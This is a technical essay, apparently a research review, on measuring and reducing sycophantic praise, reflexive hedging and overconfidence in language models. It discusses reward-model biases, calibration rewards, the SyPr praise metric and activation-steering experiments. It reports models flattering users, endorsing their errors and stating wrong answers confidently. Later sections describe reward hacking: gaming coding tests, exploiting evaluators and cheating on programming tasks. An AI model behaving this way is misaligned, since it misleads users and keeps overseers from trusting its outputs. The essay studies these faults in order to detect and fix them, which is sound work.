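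Hedges also change meaning between topics in real models. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), Liu, Zong and colleagues measured how accurate seven models were when they used phrases such as "fairly certain", then used each phrase's accuracy to predict how often new answers containing it would be right. The average calibration error was about 8 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and about 18 points on questions from other datasets.

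In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared the models' hedges with the consistency of their answers rather than the accuracy. To measure consistency, they sampled more answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted each sentence in the original answer. The models used different hedges at similar levels of consistency, so "possibly" and "probably" meant nearly the same thing.

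Whether the model hedged at all mattered more than which hedge it used. When Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, Qwen3-32B's ranking of the phrases was similar across datasets, with an average correlation of 0.88. Without that category, the correlation fell to 0.27. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.86 to 0.39, although one small model's ranking barely changed. The prompts asked the models to hedge when uncertain, so unprompted hedges may behave differently.

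For most of these models, then, banning one particular hedge would lose little information if the model replaced it with another. Substitution defeats a ban on praise, but with hedges it preserves the useful signal of uncertainty. Banning every hedge would lose most of the information, because readers could no longer distinguish hedged answers from unhedged ones.

### Training pressures for and against caveats

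Some rewards used in training favor disclaimers. The safety rubric in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) lists "relevant and clear disclaimers where necessary" among the signs of an appropriate reply. A grader that can't distinguish necessary disclaimers from unnecessary ones would reward both, as in the earlier case where boilerplate satisfied a health rubric.

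A reward model can also learn from its training data to prefer hedged answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes one trained on pairs in which the preferred answer tended to be longer and more hedged. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 afterward. The preferred answers also differed in other ways, such as having more exclamation marks, so this doesn't isolate the effect of hedges.

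A hedge sometimes scores well because it sounds expert. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model and identified six features that the model might be rewarding without good reason. One was "quantified uncertainty", which can make an answer seem more credible without improving it. Reward models can also favor vague answers. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with most people about vagueness more than half the time.

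*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses in late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, and controlling for features such as length, each additional standard deviation of refusal or disclaimer language went with a rating 2.14 points lower on a 100-point scale. Caution phrases made almost no difference to ratings (0.05 points), and people didn't see responses with more of them as safer.

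These results suggest that raters' preferences aren't the main source of reflexive hedges, at least in this dataset. But they don't show that people dislike disclaimers themselves, because the measure combined disclaimers with refusals, which leave the user without an answer.

Reward models often give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues found that all five reward models they tested scored wrong answers stated directly higher than hedged ones, even though a hedge would help the user most when the answer is wrong.

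Rewarding predicted user satisfaction can have the same effect. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a judge scored responses on how satisfied the user was likely to be. Responses with caution phrases tended to score lower in every test setting, and those with referrals to a professional tended to score lower in two. In those two settings, responses that asked the user a question tended to score higher, so this reward could discourage caveats and encourage sign-offs.

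Even a reward for accuracy can discourage a model from expressing real uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" always scores 0. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies this incentive to guess as a key limitation of such rewards.

A model that goes through several of these stages can therefore learn to add disclaimers to its answers to harmless medical questions and also to state a wrong date with complete confidence. Making it hedge more or less overall would fix one fault and worsen the other.

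### What Kimi K2's rules may have suppressed

The rubrics that penalize praise in Kimi K2's training also prohibit disclaimers and hedges, such as "this may not be accurate" and "I might be wrong". In a section of its *Kimi K2* report on the rubrics' limitations, Moonshot warns that the model "may occasionally overstate certainty" as a result. Moonshot also attributes this to the rubrics rewarding direct, decisive answers, even to complex or open-ended questions.

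The published wording of K2's two outright bans doesn't mention hedges, but the ban on self-praise probably came to cover any comment by the model on its own answer. "This fully answers your question" and "I might be wrong" are both such comments, but the first inflates the grader's score, while the second may warn the user about an error.

Moonshot didn't measure how much certainty K2 overstated. Model A from the earlier example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose training deducts 0.3 for every hedge, β is 0.1, and the answers themselves don't change. Suppose also that model A is equally likely to hedge any of its wrong answers, and equally likely to hedge any of its right ones. Training then divides the odds of a hedge by about 20 for both wrong and right answers, according to the formula from the first section.

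| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 84 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Right answers with a hedge | 196 of 880 | 12 of 880 |
| Error rate of hedged answers | 30% | 50% |
| Error rate of unhedged answers | 5% | 11% |

With the penalty, 108 errors carry no hedge, up from 36. A developer who looked only at the two error rates might still think the penalty had worked well, because the remaining hedges are more reliable than before. A developer therefore has to track the share of errors that carry a hedge as well as the gap in error rates.

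Fein and colleagues saw a similar loss when they tried to remove a bias toward confidence from finished reward models. They attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. Ideally, a model would prefer "high" on questions where it could identify the right answer and "low" on the others. They measured the correlation between the preferred label and whether the model could identify the right answer, then edited the models at several strengths, as they had for hedging.

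| Reward model | No edit | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

The full edit doubled the correlation for the first model but removed most of it for the second, whose preferences had already tracked its knowledge fairly well. A stronger edit removed nearly all the useful signal from both. The right strength depended on the model, so a developer would have to measure calibration each time as well as check that the bias had shrunk.

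### Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

Instead of penalizing hedges, a developer can make honest ones pay. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. That beats 0 only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

At λ = 1, which the paper suggests for homework help, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. At λ = 100, its suggestion for medical diagnosis, the threshold is about 99%.

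This reward teaches a model when to decline, but a user may prefer an answer that is 70% likely to be right, with a warning, to no answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* offers no reward for that middle course. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does, by having the model state a confidence q with each answer and adding a term based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. In its simplest form the reward is

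reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question.

| Stated confidence | Average deduction |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.27 |

The deduction is smallest when the stated confidence matches the model's true accuracy, which makes the score a proper scoring rule. A reward for correctness alone would be 0.7 in all three rows, so it would not encourage accurate reports of doubt.

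Under this reward, giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence avoids any deduction but earns 0. A model that is right with probability p and reports that probability earns p − p(1 − p) on average, or p², which is 0.49 in the example. The best strategy is therefore to give the most likely answer and report its probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* describes a proof that this holds for a particular class of scoring rules.

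Checking a whole chat reply is harder because one reply can contain many claims. *LoVeC* (2025) attaches a confidence score to each statement and rewards the model when the score is close to the statement's factual accuracy. This requires a fact-checker, so it doesn't help much with advice or predictions, where hedges are common and nobody can look up the answer.

### Turning confidence into words

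Most users don't want a percentage after every sentence. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to use ordinary hedges in proportion to their consistency:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. Software estimates the confidence in each answer from how often the other answers contradict it.
3. A second model rewrites the answer with a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence. For example, "possible" covers 40–55%, "likely" 55–70% and "very likely" 80–90%.
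4. The original model trains on the rewritten answers.

A score from 0 to 1 measures how well the model's wording matches its consistency, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did nearly as well on two other sets of questions. Training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

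However, if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, this method teaches it to call that answer certain, because it measures consistency rather than accuracy. The method also works by imitation and leaves any reward model unchanged. The new hedges could therefore disappear if the developer then ran reinforcement learning with a reward model that prefers direct answers, like those Fein and colleagues tested.

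Accurate hedges can also become stock phrases. One of the trained model's answers begins "It is very likely that Woody Allen was the director". "It is very likely that" is useful information here, but it would soon become tiresome if it opened every reply.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few phrasings and that the usual measures of faithful hedging don't penalize repetition. Partly to avoid this repetition, their method separates the confidence from the wording.

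In the first stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to give each sentence a numerical confidence that matches its consistency. The reward also covers correctness and ordinary calibration, which discourages the model from being consistently wrong. Training gives extra weight to responses whose confidence scores are better than average if the model also judged correctly how good those scores were. In the second stage, another model rewrites the response using hedges suited to the scores, the audience and the requested style.

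Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report that the extra weighting improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the method's hedges to those of the strongest alternative 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as variety, naturalness and helpfulness. The developer can change the style without repeating the first stage, but has to run a second model on each response.

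### Penalizing only empty caveats

Calibration training addresses uncertainty about whether an answer is right, but it doesn't directly address boilerplate such as "consult a professional", which doesn't indicate how accurate the answer is. To identify boilerplate, a grader can check whether the caveat would fit any answer. The safety rubric mentioned earlier penalizes advice such as "be careful" without specifics, as well as excessive apologies that don't improve safety.

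A developer could automate a version of this test by showing a grader only the caveat and four questions on similar topics, then asking which question the reply was answering. If the grader does no better than chance (25%), the caveat isn't specific to the answer. "Consult a professional before taking any medicine" would fail if all four questions were about medicines. "This may not apply to the slow-release tablets" would probably pass if only one question was about a drug sold in that form.

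But this test would also reject "I'm not sure", which fits any answer but was useful in model A because of when it appeared. It makes sense to apply the test only to boilerplate advice and leave plain statements of doubt to the calibration reward. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly distinguishes excessive qualifications from real uncertainty.

Graders can also ask for the reason behind a doubt. The honesty rubric in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives a higher score to a response that specifies what it is unsure about than to one that expresses only general doubt. "The year is right, but I'm unsure of the month because two accounts disagree" gives the user something to check. But rewarding such reasons also gives the model an incentive to invent disagreements, since a specific doubt looks more credible than a vague one, so the grader has to verify the reasons it rewards.

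A milder approach is to allow a certain number of hedges and penalize only the excess. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this when training a model to describe images, since the model could otherwise mislead the grader by hedging everything. Longer descriptions get a larger allowance. Each hedge beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The allowance leaves room for real uncertainty, but the penalty doesn't encourage the model to hedge where it is most likely to be wrong.

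Any of these penalties can remove too many hedges, and a count of hedges would make that look like success. The audit that Liu and colleagues wrote for BiasReducer checks for this by flagging "unsupported confidence", meaning responses that omit appropriate caveats or present guesses as facts, alongside sycophancy and needless length. If flags for unsupported confidence become more common as hedges become rarer, the penalty is removing warnings that users needed.

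## Testing whether the flattery is gone or only the phrase

A falling count of stock praise can mislead a developer as easily as a falling count of hedges. Suppose that "Great question!" opens 60% of a model's replies and that a remedy cuts this to 1%. The invented figures below show three outcomes that would fit that result.

| Share of replies with | Before | Less praise | Paraphrased praise | Praise moved deeper |
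|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" as the opener | 60% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Other praise in the first sentence | 5% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Praise later in the reply | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

A search for "Great question!" finds the phrase in 1% of responses whether the flattery is gone, reworded or moved further down. Searching first sentences for any compliment would catch the reworded praise but miss praise that comes later. Even a complete count of compliments wouldn't be enough to measure flattery, because some compliments are deserved.

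### Comparing praise with what the user did

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues propose a measure, SyPr, that subtracts the praise a user has earned from the praise the model gave:

1. A language model reads the reply sentence by sentence. It decides whether each sentence praises the person, their process or their result, and rates the strength of the praise from 0 to 1. Adding up the ratings gives the observed praise of each kind.
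2. A formula estimates how much praise the user's contribution warrants.
3. The excess is the observed praise minus the warranted praise, or zero if the model gave less than the user had earned. The final score is a weighted sum of the excess for the three kinds.

"That's correct" counts as weak praise. Sympathy ("That sounds frustrating") and encouragement ("Keep trying") don't count, because they don't evaluate the user.

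The warranted amount depends on the quality of the contribution, V, and the user's expected ability, E, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For a math problem, V is 1 if the user's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and E is the share of such problems that this kind of user would get right. After fitting the formula to human judgments, the researchers arrived at

warranted praise = 3.22 × sigmoid(−1.34 + 4.23 × (V − E))

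The table applies it to grade-school math, using two of the paper's estimates of expected ability, 0.08 for a five-year-old and 0.99 for an engineer. The last column assumes the reply contains one compliment of strength 0.8.

| User and answer | Warranted praise | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, right | 2.98 | 0 |
| Five-year-old, wrong | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Engineer, right | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Engineer, wrong | 0.01 | 0.79 |

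Under Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula, a child's wrong answer warrants nearly as much praise as an engineer's right one, which some readers will dispute. They accept that any such standard is a value judgment, and they designed the formula so that others can refit it. A school, for example, might allow more encouragement than a company that advises professionals.

To check the measure, two of the researchers labeled whether the praise was excessive in 1,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They fitted the formula on some of the labels and tested it on the rest. Two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, also labeled replies without any training in the method. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen excessive reply above a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 0.5 by chance.

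| Method | AUROC, researchers' labels | AUROC, teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifier trained on the labels | 0.613 | – |
| GPT-5.4 as judge of the whole exchange | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Earlier measures of social sycophancy | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Observed praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
| SyPr | 0.919 | 0.843 |

SyPr matches the teachers' labels less closely than the researchers' labels, so part of its score reflects the researchers' idea of too much praise. But it beats the alternatives on both sets.

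Observed praise alone does better than the GPT-5.4 judge. A developer who knows nothing about the users can therefore improve on an overall verdict by having a model label each sentence. GPT-5.4's sentence labels agreed well with people's, so its weakness as a judge seems to come from having to weigh the whole reply at once.

SyPr is harder to use on live conversations because someone has to know how good the user's contribution was. In the tests, that information came from benchmarks with answer keys or scoring rubrics.

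### How much excess praise four models gave

Vennemeyer and colleagues ran the models on 13,200 test cases. The simulated users ranged from five-year-olds to professors. They offered answers to math, chemistry and economics questions, moral arguments of varying quality, and empty statements that they claimed were profound.

| Model | Replies with any praise | Replies with excessive praise |
|---|---|---|
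| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.2% | 32.3% |

Sonnet 4.6 flatters more than GPT-5.4 when measured by the count of praise, but less when measured by SyPr. Neither ranking is reliable, because human labelers found excessive praise in 18.6% of Sonnet 4.6's replies and 17.0% of GPT-5.4's, a difference well within the margin of error.

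GPT-5.4's figures are also inconsistent. Half of the test cases ended with "What do you think?", and the paper gives GPT-5.4 rates of 15.2% and 7.1% for the two halves. Those average to 11.2%, not the reported 15.1%, whereas the other three models' figures average correctly. If 11.2% is right, GPT-5.4's rate is slightly below Sonnet 4.6's.

The rate of excessive praise varies much more between subjects than between those two models. Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, 1.3% of those about economics and 0.3% of those about chemistry. GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. A developer who checked 100 of Sonnet 4.6's chemistry replies would have a 74% chance of finding no excessive praise.

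The mix of subjects can also distort counts from real traffic. If 20% of conversations were about moral questions and the rest about chemistry, Sonnet 4.6 would overpraise in 8.6% of all conversations. If the share of moral questions fell to 10%, the rate would drop to 4.5% with no change in the model.

Most of the praise was for the user's result rather than their character or effort, and the most common theme was insight. When a simulated therapist gave a shallow reason why being a physician is moral, Sonnet 4.6 called it "a strong, nuanced answer that most people would not arrive at naturally." Praise for completing a task, such as "You did a great job here", was much more likely to be deserved. A ban on "Great job!" could therefore remove mostly accurate praise and leave the compliments most likely to mislead.

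GPT-5.4's praise also varied too little with how much users had earned. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the test cases into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's observed praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Halving all of its praise would still give users in the lowest group about five times what they had earned, and users in the highest group, who already received too little, would get even less.

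The rate of excessive praise and the overall rate of praise can move in opposite directions. When the user added "What do you think?", Sonnet 4.6's rate of excessive praise rose from 10.0% to 13.9%, although it praised slightly less often overall.

*Sycophantic Praise* doesn't specify whether the models had system prompts. It describes the model as receiving only the user's contribution in the cases without the added question, which suggests that the models had none. If so, the figures describe the trained models and not ChatGPT or the Claude app, whose system prompts may suppress some of this praise. Running the same cases with and without a consumer app's system prompt would measure how much praise it suppresses.

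### What system cards report

Developers often summarize sycophancy in one line. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, then adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. In ordinary English, a wet blanket is someone who dampens other people's enthusiasm, so the caveat points to the opposite fault from flattery, and making a model discouraging can lower its sycophancy score.

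Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the two models clearer than their predecessors. The models may use less filler, but better organization would also make them clearer, so the finding is weak evidence about flattery.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5's sycophancy score was about a third of GPT-4o's. But a single score can't show whether the model praises users less, agrees less often with their mistakes, or both. GPT-5 rarely adopts a false answer that a user asserts with authority, yet it is still substantially sycophantic when people ask for open-ended personal advice.

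### Praise and agreement inside the model

An earlier experiment suggests why one form of sycophancy can improve without the other. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for praise and agreement in the internal activity of several language models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over replies that showed a behavior and over replies that didn't, then subtracted:

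direction = average with the behavior − average without it

They used arithmetic problems and simple facts that the model got right under neutral questioning, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy. They independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply contained praise. One reply to a user who thinks that 18 − 12 is 5 contains both praise and sycophantic agreement: "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5."

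This gave them directions for praise, agreement with wrong claims and agreement with right ones. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Qwen3-30B, the similarity between the two kinds of agreement fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to about 0.07 by layer 25, so the model represented warranted and sycophantic agreement differently even though the words could be the same. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer.

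The researchers also added a multiple of each direction to the model's activity as it wrote, because finding different directions doesn't prove that a model uses them separately. The table gives the average effect across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction added | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
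| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Each direction mainly changed its own behavior, though praise was less cleanly separated in the Llama model. The researchers also deleted the directions for sycophantic agreement from Qwen3-30B's activity and could then no longer detect that behavior (AUROC of about 0.44–0.55). Deleting the directions for praise did not affect detection of sycophantic agreement.

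A model that never praises its users could still endorse every mistake they make. Training a model to correct its users might also leave it telling them how insightful they are.

The evidence for praise is weaker than the evidence for agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote compliments into replies to create their examples, and the more realistic benchmarks they used test agreement, not praise. They increased praise but didn't reduce it, because the models rarely praised anyone on these questions. We can therefore only infer that suppressing praise would also leave agreement unaffected. Their direction for praise doesn't distinguish earned from unearned compliments, so a developer who used it to suppress flattery might suppress useful feedback too.

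The clear separation between the two kinds of agreement seems to conflict with what Fein and colleagues found in reward models, where they couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement without causing other harm. The models and methods differ, but where the edits were made may help explain the conflict. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions partly realigned from layer 30 onward. Fein and colleagues edited the numbers that produce the final score, where the signals may have merged again.

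Training can also change praise and agreement together even though they have separate directions, and a reward that favors both will probably increase both. Earlier researchers had reduced "sycophancy" with a single direction computed from mixed examples, and Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that such a direction overlaps with both praise and agreement.

### Repairing one habit at a time

Training a model in one habit can also strengthen another, even when the two have less in common than praise and agreement. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit weaknesses in a reward. Training it only to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although that training didn't reward sycophancy. Training it only on sycophancy raised the rate at which it gamed coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

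A developer could therefore stop rewarding flattery and still see it increase because of a loophole in a coding test. An ordinary assistant may show less of this effect than the Hacker, which the researchers trained to look for exploits. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar results in other experiments. In one, models that had succeeded at easy forms of gaming were more likely to exploit their evaluators later. In another, models that learned from examples of minor reward hacking found new hacks in new settings.

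Repairing one habit can also reduce others. The researchers who trained the Hacker also trained an Auditor to detect exploitation, and used it to reduce three habits. The table compares the results of repairing one habit, a different one, and all three.

| Habit measured | No repair | Repair aimed at another habit | Repair aimed at all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 72.4% | 42.1% (length) | 39.2% |
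| Length in tokens | 347 | 178 (sycophancy) | 165 |
| Gaming of code | 61.3% | 48.2% (sycophancy) | 21.4% |

Fixing the bias toward length reduced sycophancy 91% as much as fixing everything did. Fixing sycophancy achieved only 33% of the possible reduction in gaming of coding tasks. Long answers and sycophantic ones may both exploit how a reward model scores prose, whereas gaming a coding task exploits a different kind of check.

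A developer who fixes one habit can't assume the others improved, got worse or stayed the same. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports sycophancy as a single rate, so its results can't show whether praise and agreement fell together. OpenAI's score for GPT-5 and Liu and colleagues' scores for assistants trained on an edited reward model have the same limitation.

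### Five tests

Anyone with API access to a model can run the first three of these tests. The other two need the developer's reward and training setup.

| Test | A good result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the system prompt | Praise stays rare | An instruction is all that holds the habit down |
| Look for paraphrases | Unearned praise falls in any wording and anywhere in the reply | The model has reworded or moved the phrase |
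| Test agreement separately | The model endorses fewer wrong claims and as many right ones | Compliments fell but endorsement of errors didn't |
| Score matched pairs with the reward model | Adding unearned praise doesn't raise the score | The reward model still favors the kinds of praise tested |
| Train further | Praise doesn't return | The reward used in that training still favors praise |

Removing the system prompt is the easiest test, and Codex users could try a version of it because OpenAI's goblin ban was removable. Smaller differences take more replies to detect. Twenty replies with the prompt and twenty without are plenty to tell a rate of 60% from one of 3%, but reliably telling 4% from 2% takes about 1,100 of each.

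Anthropic already does something similar for other risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in production. The test would also be useful where a developer has promised to fix a problem in training. Anthropic used its system prompt to patch problems with self-harm and child safety, then wrote that it was working on them in training for future models. Running those models without the prompt would show whether the training had worked.

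A model trained with a penalty on listed phrases can pass this test and still flatter in other words. To detect that, evaluators should have a grader that wasn't used in training label every sentence of the reply. They should test the model on contributions of known quality, including poor ones, and on subjects where models overpraise, such as moral arguments. When a simulated teacher offered "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Sonnet 4.6 said it had "a poetic, contemplative quality". A search for stock openers would miss this praise.

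To test for agreement, the developer can take questions that the model answers correctly by itself and add a user's claim, right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half. The developer should report the two halves separately. Suppose a model endorsed 95% of right claims and 40% of wrong ones before a remedy, and 70% and 15% afterward. It now endorses far fewer mistakes, but only because it agrees less with all claims, right or wrong. Some test conversations should also last several turns, because a model may correct a user once and then give in. SYCON-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Vennemeyer and colleagues used, records the turn at which the model gives in.

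These three tests examine what the model writes. To find out what its training rewards, a developer can score each reply with and without an added compliment, as in the earlier tests of reward models. The compliments should include some that aren't on the list of suppressed phrases, and the users should include some who earned praise and some who didn't. If "Great question!" lowers the reward by 0.7 while "What a thoughtful thing to ask!" raises it by 0.3, training discourages the stock phrase but still rewards another compliment. The developer should score the pairs with every signal that contributes to the reward, including any based on users' clicks.

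Nobody can list every possible compliment in advance, so the most thorough test is to continue training with the reward that the next model will face and measure praise at regular intervals. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures cheating on programming tasks in this way, testing models before fine-tuning, after it, and after reinforcement learning. The choice of test also matters, because all of the models cheated less on a harder set of problems, and the paper attributes this to cheating being more difficult there, not to the models having lost the tendency.

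Further training can fail to reveal a remaining bonus for praise if praise has become too rare to be reinforced. In the idealized model from the first section, with a bonus of 0.3 and β at 0.1, praise that starts at 0.01% of replies would reach only 0.2%, which a developer could easily miss. One solution is to fine-tune a copy of the model until about 5% of its replies contain unearned praise, and then continue the reinforcement learning. Praise should then rise to about 51% if the bonus is still there, stay near 5% if it is gone, and fall if the reward now penalizes praise.

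A full training run for every candidate remedy would be expensive. *SimHack* (2026) describes a cheaper simulation, run before reinforcement learning starts, that predicts when detectable reward hacking will begin. Its predictions held up when the researchers changed the model size, the learning rate, the number of sampled replies or the order of the prompts. They recommend it for comparing the risks of different training recipes, not as an exact substitute for training. A developer could use it to choose which remedies to test with a full run, after checking that it predicts flattery as well as it predicts other kinds of reward hacking.
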